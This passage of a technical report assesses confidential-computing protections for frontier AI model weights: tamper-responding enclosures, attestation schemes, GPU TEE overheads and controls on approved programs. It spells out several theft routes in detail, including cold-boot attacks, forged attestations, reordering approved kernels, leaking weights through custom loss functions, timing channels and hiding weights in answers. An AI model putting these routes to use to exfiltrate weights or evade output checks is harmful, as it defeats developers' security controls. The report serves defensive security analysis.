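Encrypted HBM would also leave the compute cores exposed, because they have to work on unencrypted data. Tessera treats everything on the chip as trusted. Its threat model leaves out attackers who cut the chip open, cause faults with sudden changes in voltage, or tamper with it at the factory. To resist those attackers, the hardware has to detect the attack and destroy its secrets before they can be read.

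### Tamper-responding enclosures

The table compares the levels of FIPS 140-3, the standard that RAND wanted its sealed device to exceed:

| Level | Main physical requirements | What an attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | No special obstacle |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | A later inspection may reveal the attack |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover or door | Opening it the normal way destroys the secrets |
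| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any side, with protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | Drilling, cutting, freezing or overheating should also destroy the secrets |

The SL5 Task Force requires at least level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but sets no level for accelerators. Level 2 achieves little against an operator with unlimited time and privacy, because the operator may also inspect the seals. Level 3 may not stop an attacker who goes through a wall of the enclosure instead of a door. Level 4 is the first that tries to protect against an owner who can attack from any direction.

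Small HSMs can reach level 4. A typical design wraps the circuit board in a fine mesh of conductors and seals it in resin. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The module uses little power, so its heat can escape through the resin.

Racks of the Vera Rubin class draw over 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. To carry away 100 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 °C, the cooling system has to pump about 2.4 litres a second through the rack. An enclosure around the whole rack would need openings for water pipes, heavy power cables and network connections, and the designer would have to make sure that nobody could pass a probe through any of them.

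Repairs are a further problem. According to AgentWiki, the rack's modular, cable-free trays make servicing 18 times faster. But a level 4 enclosure has to treat an engineer who pulls out a tray as an attacker, so replacing one failed part could make all 72 GPUs erase their secrets. A blocked coolant pipe might have the same effect, since the enclosure also has to react to abnormal temperatures.

A designer could instead protect each accelerator package. The pipes, cables and trays would stay outside, and the rest of the rack would remain easy to repair. But all data leaving the package would have to be encrypted, and the accelerator would have to obtain the key to the weights by itself. Heat would still be a problem. If 72 GPUs shared 100 kilowatts equally, each package would give off about 1.4 kilowatts, and that heat would have to pass through the protective layer to reach the cooling plate.

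A Blackwell Ultra could erase the weights by overwriting its entire HBM, which would take about 0.04 seconds at 8 TB per second, as long as it still had power. An attacker might therefore cut the power first and cool the memory so that its contents fade more slowly (a cold-boot attack). If the HBM were encrypted, the chip would only have to erase one short key, and a small reserve of power could guarantee that. Memory encryption and tamper detection therefore work much better together than alone.

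More radical hardware will take longer to arrive. The Ritual engineer describes a research programme, the Trustless TEE Initiative, to develop chips that regenerate their keys from tiny variations in the silicon. Probing tends to destroy those variations, which destroys the key too. Work on the component that signs with such keys is planned to take four years, and the full TEE still needs a feasibility study.

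### Guards, shielding and inspection

The other option is to stop attackers from reaching the machine, which is how cloud companies protect their hardware today. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would have to get the equipment past all of these, install it in a live system and come back out with the data. The engineer calls such an attack "loud", because a chain of people would know about it.

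The SL5 Task Force would go further by using the shielded racks described earlier and inspecting new parts for counterfeits and tampering. Shielding doesn't protect against someone who can touch the hardware. Inspection matters because many people handle a machine before it reaches the site. An attacker who extracts an attestation key at the warehouse can forge attestations from anywhere until someone revokes the key.

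A remote developer also needs to know that a machine is at the guarded site. Ordinary attestation cannot show this, because it identifies the chip but not its location. In Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the site signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. The developer's key service releases a key only if the number in the attestation has such a certificate. If an attacker extracts a key from a processor outside the site and uses it to forge an attestation, the attestation still carries that processor's number, so the service refuses it.

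In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has designed a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers a version for registered cloud companies. Some blockchain projects instead use human witnesses to confirm that a particular processor is in a particular company's data centre, but so far the witnesses check only once.

These schemes would stop most outsiders from exploiting TEE.fail, and would cost far less than a new chip. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for physical security. The certificate identifies who has the machine, so if the developer is worried that this company might open it, the certificate only confirms that the company has it.

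If the developer, the data centre operator and an outside inspector each put their own lock and cameras on the cage around a rack, none of them could open it alone. This would satisfy the one-organisation rule as long as the guards resisted bribery and threats, but the three organisations could still agree to unlock the cage together. Guards alone therefore cannot satisfy the no-access rule, however many organisations take part, because the rule requires hardware that resists all of its keepers.

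### A test that would settle it

Both sides of this dispute rely heavily on judgements about attacks that nobody has publicly tried. Nevo's proposed sites, where specialists would try to break into AI hardware, could replace these judgements with results.

The organisers would load a Blackwell server and a Vera Rubin rack with a dummy model made of random numbers, so that they could check any value an attacker recovered. They would then hand several dozen identical systems to an independent team and treat it as the owner. The team would control the host software, receive the makers' design documents and have a year to open, probe and destroy as many chips as it liked. It would succeed if it did any of the following:

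- recovered a chosen block of weights from a running accelerator
- persuaded the key service to release the key to a machine without a TEE
- opened a tamper-protected package before it erased its contents

The organisers should publish the money, time and number of chips that each successful attack took. If the team succeeded for a few thousand dollars, no developer could claim that the product keeps weights from the company that houses it. If the team failed after spending $10 million, developers could reasonably trust the hardware against an ordinary data centre company, but not yet against a state that can spend a hundred times as much. Only a government laboratory could run the test at that scale, and it might have reasons to keep the result secret.

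## Whether the protection covers thousands of chips at a usable speed

Even a chip that nobody could open would protect only the part of a model that fits inside it. Developers run a large model on several linked accelerators and train it on thousands, so the protection has to cover everything that passes between them. It also has to be fast enough that developers leave it switched on. Several groups have measured how much protection slows down models running on a single server, and with well-tuned software the slowdown is small. Nobody seems to have published a measurement for training across many servers.

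### The measured cost

NVIDIA's figure of "up to 98%" of normal speed comes from an inference test on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, described in its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The company ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss over the 14 settings tested was 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary. NVIDIA used patched inference software, and without such patches the loss can be many times larger.

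*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the two modes on a server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and models for both. The table shows its results alongside NVIDIA's and those of two papers introduced earlier.

| Test | Hardware | Model and work | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One Intel processor with TDX | Llama 2, inference | 5.5–10.7% |
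| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Two Intel processors with TDX | Llama 2, inference | 12–24% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, inference | 4–8% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, inference, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 server | Several models, inference, standard software | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference, standard software | 34–39% |
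| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, inference, patched software | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), inference, patched software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Models of 41B and 43B, training | 10–13% |

Processor TEEs cannot replace GPUs at this scale. In a TEE spanning two processors, a 70-billion-parameter model took more than 200 milliseconds to produce each word, and 200 milliseconds per word is roughly the speed at which people read. The performance loss on two processors was also about twice that on one, partly because the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them. Confidential mode on GPUs likewise slows computation inside a chip only slightly, but slows data moving on and off the chip much more.

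### Why larger batches reduce the cost

On a B300, the speed of a large matrix multiplication fell from 1,574 to 1,570 trillion operations per second, a loss of about 0.2%. This fits the earlier conclusion that the GPU does not encrypt its own memory. Transfers from the host slowed far more. *The Serialized Bridge* reports a drop from 55 to 11 GB per second for a single CUDA context, which is roughly one program's session with the GPU. Commands are also slower, because the driver has to encrypt each one. Asad and Grunseid found that handing the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45.

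One of Asad and Grunseid's tests shows how these delays add up. A single B200 ran Qwen3.5-9B for eight requests at once, so each step produced eight tokens:

- In ordinary mode it produced 1,772 tokens per second, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.5 milliseconds.
- In confidential mode it produced 1,179 tokens per second, so a step took 6.8 milliseconds.
- The software handed the GPU about 185 pieces of work per step. At 12 microseconds each, that accounts for 2.2 of the 2.3 extra milliseconds.

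The number of pieces does not depend on how many requests the GPU handles at once. If a larger batch made each step last 15 milliseconds, the same delay would lengthen the step by about 15% instead of 50%. For a 50-millisecond step, the increase would be less than 5%.

Developers can also have the host send commands to the GPU less often. A CUDA graph records a sequence of operations so that the host can start them all with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, using CUDA graphs cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

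The two Blackwell studies disagree about the exact cause. *The Serialized Bridge* attributes almost all the time lost in one test to small memory copies, which ran 44 times slower than usual, rather than to launching work. But both studies found that it helps to have a separate thread handle the copying. The GPU then no longer waits for it, and most of the lost speed returns.

Larger batches help less when several GPUs share a model, because the GPUs encrypt every byte they exchange and a larger batch gives them more to exchange. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss rose from about zero at eight requests to about 5% at 64. Longer answers cut the loss from 14% at 256 tokens to 1% at 2,048, because the exchange that adds the most overhead happens while the GPUs process the prompt. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

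Speed is no longer a good reason to leave confidential mode off during inference. However, the mode makes it harder to find out why a system is slow, because it turns off the GPU's performance counters.

### What leaks around the encryption

While reconstructing how the H100 works, Gu and colleagues looked for gaps in its encryption, partly by reading the shared memory that an attacker on the host could see. They found six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

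| Route | What an attacker on the host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Could read the headers but not the contents, and might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Could distinguish large transfers from small ones by their timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Could see when a fault occurred, but not its details |
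| Unified memory, which gives host and GPU one set of addresses | Could read signed set-up commands and alter the queue that holds them |
| Clearing of used memory | Could read the clearing commands and falsify the signal that they had finished |
| CUDA, which runs programs and moves their data | Unknown, because NVIDIA's code is closed |

None of the first five routes exposed weights, but they revealed what the machine was doing and gave an attacker some ways to disrupt it. A false signal that memory had been cleared is perhaps the most worrying, because the driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. Even so, the GPU's firewall would block the host from that memory, and Gu and colleagues did not recover any data this way.

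Weights travel by the CUDA route, the only one that Gu and colleagues could not inspect fully. They saw CUDA fetch the right encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts weights before sending them. Asad and Grunseid found some independent support for this when they copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to its host and counted 17,505 calls to the host's decryption software. Those calls processed 8.44 GiB in total. Bulk data on this route therefore seems to be encrypted, but the count does not show whether NVIDIA's closed code handles the keys safely.

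Gu and colleagues also read the H100's entire 16 MB space of control registers from the host. Confidential mode hid nearly all of it, but 1,042 of about 4.2 million fields returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what those fields do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team but do not record a reply. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for clearing memory, while older ones reused a general key.

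An attacker can exploit a second leak with access only to another GPU in the victim's server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a victim and an attacker each used one GPU in the same server, as if each had rented one. Both GPUs use the same host memory, so the attacker's reads slow down when the victim's GPU writes to it. From these delays, the attacker could estimate the length of each of the victim's answers, with a correlation of up to 0.99. For some models, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request.

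The attack worked only against models that constantly move data to host memory because they do not fit on the GPU, and even then it failed about a third of the time. A standard production system leaked nothing measurable. Transfers through bounce buffers, which confidential mode uses, also gave no signal, so a confidential GPU may be a poor target. An operator can nearly eliminate the channel by giving the two customers separate memory controllers.

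Timing reveals information about the workload, not the weights, unless the victim's program cooperates with the attacker. Song and colleagues used such a program to send data through timing at 20 to 50 bits per second with few errors. At 50 bits per second, sending a 1 TB model would take about 5,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key that decrypts it would take about five seconds. The channel therefore matters only if somebody has already placed a malicious program where it can read the key.

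### Links within a rack and between racks

A model that fits on eight Blackwell GPUs, or on one Vera Rubin rack, can run inside a single protected group. To serve more users, the developer starts more copies, which don't need to exchange weights. Inference can therefore grow to thousands of chips without a protected network between racks.

On four B200s, encrypting the NVLink connections inside the group reduced their raw speed by 11–18% and made small writes about four times slower. For all-reduce, an operation that adds up results from every GPU, Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10%, but the rates they list, 185 and 156 GB per second, work out to a 16% loss.

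The operator still controls the switches between GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a customer cannot verify the software that manages these switches or the routes it sets. Misrouted traffic should remain unreadable as long as the GPUs encrypt it, so controlling the switches mainly lets the operator disrupt the system.

Training is harder because it has to connect many racks. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this direct access, so data has to go from the GPU to its host, across the network to another host, and then to that host's GPU, with encryption at each stage.

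Suppose each copy of a 1 TB model occupies 64 GPUs, and many copies train on different data. After every step, the copies must average their gradients, which are about as large as the weights. With the common ring method, each GPU sends about 31 GB, roughly twice its 16 GB share. Transferring that much to the host takes about half a second at the B300's ordinary rate of 57 GB per second and 2.6 seconds at the confidential rate of 12 GB per second, not counting the time the host needs to encrypt the data for the network. Running several processes at once raised the confidential rate to 40 GB per second, so better software could recover much of the difference.

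New hardware standards may eventually restore the shortcut by letting a virtual machine admit a network card to its trusted boundary. The card would then join the trusted computing base and need auditing too. Linux gained its first support for this mechanism in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers under NVIDIA's version 590 drivers.

Scale also creates a security problem. A run on 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers needs 1,250 confidential virtual machines, each holding a share of the weights. If each machine had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was would be about 12%. An attacker with a forged attestation might not need to break into a real machine, because a fake machine could try to join the run and request the weights.

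### Checkpoints on storage

Machines fail often in a long training run, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data from which training can resume. On current GPUs, a checkpoint leaves the chip encrypted with a session key. The virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for storage, so the virtual machine briefly holds a readable copy but the storage system never does. The accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues want would itself encrypt the checkpoint for storage, so the host would never hold a readable copy.

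Managing the encryption key is harder than saving checkpoints quickly. If 64 GPUs each saved 16 GB at 12 GB per second, the weights would leave the chips in under two seconds. But the key has to survive the failure of the machine that wrote the checkpoint, so some other service must be able to supply it. Anyone who can misuse that service can open every checkpoint of the run.

### Confidential training so far

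As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a frontier-scale training run under confidential computing. The largest published tests used eight GPUs in one server. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model and found that confidential computing increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. A 43-billion-parameter model of a different design lost 11% of its training speed. The 41-billion-parameter model lost 24% when it used FP8, a less precise number format. All of that slowdown came from encrypted communication between GPUs.

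A 13% loss would be expensive but not prohibitive. It would have added about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND reports for training GPT-4. It is harder to determine whether the loss stays at 13% when the traffic leaves the server.

Earlier results give some reason to doubt that the speed would be usable. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training in which every message between GPUs had to be encrypted and checked. With four GPUs, each training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about three times.

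Blackwell's built-in link encryption is evidently far better than this, but Lee and colleagues also identify a problem that grows with the number of chips. The ring method takes 2(N − 1) rounds of messages for N GPUs, so four GPUs need six rounds and 1,000 GPUs need 1,998. Each GPU sends about the same total amount of data but splits it into more messages, and encrypting each message adds a fixed overhead. Developers can use other patterns that need fewer rounds, and they already avoid one giant ring because it is slow even without encryption. Nobody has published how well those patterns work across racks in confidential mode.

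### Training across sites

The SL5 Task Force's single-facility rule for Weight Enclaves does not rule out a very large run. With 72 GPUs and 100 kilowatts per rack, 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 racks and at least 140 megawatts, which the largest sites can supply. But a developer could not combine several sites for a larger run in the usual way.

The limit on outgoing data is the main obstacle. Suppose a developer sets it so that 1 TB of weights would take a year to send out, which allows about 32 KB per second. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so sending it would also take a year. A limit that stops a thief from sending out the weights will therefore stop most distributed training too.

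The physical deliveries that Thiergart and colleagues would allow instead could easily carry many terabytes, but the delay between them is a problem. Ordinary training combines the results after every step. With steps of 15 seconds, each site would complete about 5,800 steps between daily deliveries, and the copies at different sites could drift apart. The Task Force's example of training that may tolerate delay better is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Sites can generate many of those attempts separately with slightly outdated weights.

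The standard lists this rule among its open questions. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Securing the link would protect against spies who tap the cable, but not against an insider who sends the weights over it, and the insider is the reason for limiting the flow.

### What a full-scale run would have to show

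A developer could measure how much the protection slows training without training a whole model twice. In a run on at least several thousand GPUs, spread over many racks, it could do 1,000 steps with the protection on and 1,000 with it off. At 15 seconds a step, the comparison would take a little over eight hours. The developer should publish the hardware, the model's size, the time lost per step and the time needed to recover from a checkpoint after a failure.

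The test should cover more than speed. While it runs, an outside team should control the hosts' software, the network and the storage, and try to recover a chosen block of weights or add a false machine to the run. The team should also check that no server has fallen back to ordinary mode without being noticed, since one unprotected machine could expose its share of the model.

If the loss stayed near 13% and the team failed, developers could keep weights inside TEEs from the first step of training. If the run slowed to half its normal speed, most developers would probably keep training on ordinary machines, where staff can copy the weights.

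## Whether approved programs can be kept from releasing the weights

Even a chip that nobody can open will run any program on its approved list. If one of those programs copies the weights into its output, the hardware encrypts the copy and sends it out like any other output. Keeping the weights inaccessible therefore depends on what the approved programs do, and even an honest approver has to be able to recognise a program that leaks the weights.

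Preventing approved programs from releasing the weights is easiest for inference, which uses one stable program and returns only text. Fine-tuning requires changing the weights. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, requires reading numbers inside the model. Training requires writing every weight, using code that researchers constantly revise.

### Three kinds of interface

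From SL3 upwards, RAND says authorised staff should reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. It suggests three kinds of interface, separate from its two storage options for SL5.

| Interface | What people may do | What should prevent copying | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Call functions that the security team has checked | The functions return too little to rebuild the weights | The public for inference, trusted researchers for other work |
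| Capped output | Run any code on a server that holds the weights | A limit on all outgoing data, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | Up to 100 people |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see any result | No network connection, and no digital devices in or out of the room | Up to 50 people |

Of the three interfaces, only reviewed functions are compatible with the no-access rule. The other two let people run their own code, so a researcher could read a few weights if output is capped, or any weight on an isolated network. On the isolated network, RAND relies on how little a person can memorise or write down.

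Checking a function for a command that copies the weights is not enough. The function described earlier returns one weight per call, so two trillion calls would release a model with two trillion weights.

A function that accepts an arbitrary loss function can leak the model's weights. Many ordinary loss functions score the model's output and also include a term calculated from the weights, to keep them small. A user who is allowed to write any formula can write one whose value reveals a chosen weight, and the system will return that value as the loss.

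Even a badly chosen function can release only as much data as it returns. At 4 bits per weight, two trillion weights contain 8 trillion bits. If each call returns a 32-bit number, a thief needs at least 250 billion calls to copy them all. That would take about 685 years at a million calls a day, but less than three days at a million calls a second. The reviewers therefore have to limit the number of calls as well as what each call does.

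### Inference

For inference, RAND's reviewed function accepts text and returns either tokens or logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. From SL4 upward, all traffic also passes through specialised hardware that supports only a simple set of requests and cannot run other code. At SL5, the computing time must not depend on the values of the weights, because an attacker could otherwise learn about them by timing the answers.

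Developers can already run this kind of restricted program on a commercial model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations, in which outside testers and a model's owner hide their material from each other inside a GPU enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. Each party submitted its code and data for approval before anything ran. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

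The pilot used one of Google's smaller and older models, and Google still had its own copy of the weights. The pilot is good evidence that a fixed inference program can serve people who must not see the weights, although the users were invited testers with little reason to attack it.

### Fine-tuning

In each cycle of fine-tuning, the model produces an output, a loss function scores it, and backpropagation works backwards from the score to calculate a correction for each weight.

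RAND proposes giving trusted researchers two functions. One accepts embedding vectors, the numerical form of an input, and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Researchers can score the output on their own machines with any formula they like, because the formula never runs on the machines that hold the weights. The corrections to the weights can stay on the machines that hold them.

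This avoids the problem with arbitrary loss functions but releases much more data than a text answer. If the final layer produces 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, every token yields 16 KB, about 4,000 times the size of the token's text. Researchers can also choose the inputs and measure the results precisely, which makes it easier to infer information about the weights.

RAND's sealed device for SL5 would instead restrict the loss function and other settings. The restrictions must be tight enough that nobody can extract the weights with the number of requests expected over the device's lifetime. RAND does not calculate that number.

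A narrower service could accept training examples, offer a few standard loss functions and return only a progress score, while keeping the tuned model inside. This would be enough for many customers, since commercial fine-tuning services already work much like this, but not for researchers who invent new training methods.

### Interpretability research

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as logits or activations (the intermediate results a model computes for a given input). White-box access includes the weights.

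Much interpretability research needs only activations, but they take up a lot of space. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 16,000 numbers in each layer for every token. At two bytes per number, one token produces 3.2 MB of activations. RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month would cover about 16,000 tokens, or 12,000 words. Researchers would have to analyse the activations inside the protected system and take out only summaries, which Thiergart and colleagues also recommend for Weight Enclaves.

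*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of this approach. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the trial on a confidential computing service sold by Tinfoil, which published the account. In the proposed arrangement, an auditor supplies the tests, a developer supplies the weights, and both agree on the program. The auditor can record activations, alter them to see how the model responds, and examine which parts of the model handle an input. Controls on outgoing data restrict and record what the auditor takes away.

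The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a research tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Confidential mode made this work take 33–38% longer, compared with about 5–7% longer for ordinary inference.

The tool's own code caused little of the extra delay. It has to copy activations between operations, so it cannot use CUDA graphs, the recorded sequences described earlier, and the host must send each operation separately. One set of timings separates the effects:

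| Set-up | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Inference without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s |
| Inference with vllm-lens, without CUDA graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

Research on the protected machine took almost five times as long as ordinary inference on an unprotected one, mainly because it ran without CUDA graphs. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could keep the graphs for layers the auditor is not examining.

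The trial suggests that grey-box research on protected hardware is practical. It is much weaker evidence that the weights cannot leak, because McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report trying to extract them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for this kind of research, with controls on outgoing data that limit how much of the model an evaluator could extract.

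Some research also needs the weights themselves, for example to trace how one part of a model influences another. An approved program could do the tracing where the weights are held and return a diagram. But researchers often choose what to look for next based on the previous result, so each new question could need another approved program.

### Training

Training needs the most access to the weights but can run with very little output. A run that returned 1,000 scores of four bytes each after every 15-second step would send out about 0.7 GB a month. Checkpoints could stay encrypted. A cap on outgoing data would hardly affect a run that was going well.

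When a training run goes wrong, engineers may need to look at individual weights and gradients, write a new test and run it within minutes. They can do this freely on RAND's isolated network, but in a Weight Enclave they would first have to get the test approved and signed, while thousands of accelerators sat idle or continued the faulty run.

Unlike a fixed inference program, training code with access to a large model could also let a thief train a small model to imitate it (distillation) and present the small model as an ordinary research result. At 4 bits per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model would take up 10 GB, or 1% of the size of a two-trillion-parameter model. RAND warns that caps on output may stop working if models that small become dangerous.

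### Approved steps in the wrong order

Checking each program separately is not enough, because the order in which the programs run can be changed. A model's computation consists of many small programs called kernels. Each kernel performs a step such as multiplying two matrices, and generating one token can take hundreds of steps. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that on NVIDIA's H100, a process on the host processor launches the kernels. Anyone who controls that process can change their order.

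This makes the composition attacks described earlier possible. One approved step might copy data within the accelerator's memory, and another might send finished results to the host. Running a model requires both, but if someone pointed the first step at the weights, the second could send them out. Reviewers cannot test every combination, because 100 approved steps can be arranged into 10^20 sequences of ten.

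As remedies, Thiergart and colleagues suggest checking the sequence of steps or allowing only fused kernels, which merge many steps into one program.

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built a working version of the sequence check. They changed the firmware of the Ascend 910A, an accelerator made by Huawei. The system works roughly as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and kernels. The owner also computes an authentication code over the kernels in their correct order, which nobody can forge without a secret key.
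2. The host loads the encrypted files into the accelerator and lists the tasks to run.
3. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task list.
4. The firmware checks that every task points to the expected kernel. It then decrypts the kernels and checks their contents and order.
5. If everything matches, the accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model.
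6. The accelerator encrypts the answer before it lets the host read that part of memory.

A separate rule lets the host copy out only the memory that holds the model's output. Without this rule, the host could declare that the output was stored in the same place as the weights, and then copy out the weights.

The checks generally slowed inference by less than 0.1% for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Inference on the much smaller GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters, slowed by 16% with a 50-token input and by 0.9% with an input of about 2,000 tokens. GPT-Neo also took 50–71% longer to load.

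These tests handled one request at a time, and the largest model was about 150 times smaller than a two-trillion-parameter one. Dhar and colleagues argue informally that the design is secure, but they exclude side channels and theft through a model's answers. The design protects the owner from the host, so it does not stop an owner from authorising a sequence that releases the weights.

A fixed sequence suits inference well. It suits interactive research poorly, because the researcher chooses each step after seeing the last result.

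Fused kernels solve the ordering problem more simply. If one program computes an entire token, the host has no steps to rearrange and can choose only the inputs and the number of runs. The reviewers must still verify that the program does not leak the weights. Dhar and colleagues list an earlier system, Honeycomb, that analyses GPU programs before they run. Thiergart and colleagues do not name anyone who has verified a full set of fused kernels for a frontier model.

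### What a proof would have to cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

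The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 MB. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs Claude has written at about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. At that rate, a program with 10 million instructions would need about 330 million lines, less than twice that total. Length alone is therefore unlikely to prevent a proof for inference software.

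The choice of which property to prove matters more. A function that returns one weight per call can run forever without crashing or misusing memory, so it could pass all of these checks. Developers need a proof about what information leaves the program.

The usual way to prove that a program keeps a secret is to show that its output does not depend on the secret. That cannot work here, because every answer depends on the weights. The proof would have to establish something like this instead:

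output = f(weights, prompt, random numbers)

Here f is the published calculation the model is supposed to perform, and only its output may leave the program. The model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and these numbers must come from a source the program cannot influence. Otherwise the program could hide data in its choice of words.

Proofs of this kind exist for other software. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published specification. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, extend to the binary code and include security theorems.

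A proof for a frontier model would also have to cover the GPU, where thousands of calculations run at once. NVIDIA keeps much of the relevant software closed, so an outsider could not complete such a proof without its help. The program that loads the weights and passes messages is a more realistic target for a proof now, because it runs on an ordinary processor.

Strict approval might become fast enough for training and interpretability research if AI models can write a new proof whenever a researcher changes a program. The library proofs do not test this, because they cover finished software whose purpose stays the same.

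### How much an output limit buys

A limit on outgoing data works even if the reviewers miss a leak, provided that they calculate the size of the model correctly. Two trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 4,000 GB. But RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, so a thief needs only 1,000 GB:

2,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes

At 50 GB a month, RAND's limit for SL5, stealing all the weights would take the 20 months calculated earlier. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights may be only a tenth of the total, which would take two months to steal. Many models consist of separate "experts", and even a portion of them might provide dangerous abilities.

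The table compares RAND's limits for different amounts of stolen data. The last column is the size of the small imitation model described above.

| Limit | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour (example for SL3) | 285 years | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 2.4 months |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |

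The limit of 400 KB an hour is about 889 bits a second. RAND says a researcher cannot read more than about 100 bits a second, so even this limit lets out more data than one person could read.

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is 12 times looser than the SL4 limit. The SL4 limit covers continuous connections such as network cables, while the SL5 limit also covers discs and documents. SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so network traffic must satisfy both limits. Someone who carried approved discs out of the building would face only the SL5 limit.

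Individual quotas are also weak against people who act together. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 GB a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove 1,000 GB, but 50 would need only 20 months. A developer could rely on individual quotas to meet the one-person rule, but it has to limit the total taken out by all researchers to meet the stricter rules.

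Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. This condition may hold for an internal research network, especially if the system removes the model's long intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, but it fails for a popular public service. If 10,000 users each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out roughly 10 TB of text a month, or 200 times RAND's SL5 limit.

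An attacker who altered the program behind such a service could hide weights in ordinary-looking answers. At one hidden bit per token, 1,000 GB would take about three months to leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking answers for hidden data. A genuine model chooses its words by a known process, so a checker can calculate how likely each word was and look for choices that do not fit. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues this work. Such checks limit how much an attacker can hide, but cannot rule out a very slow leak.

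### What ordinary answers reveal

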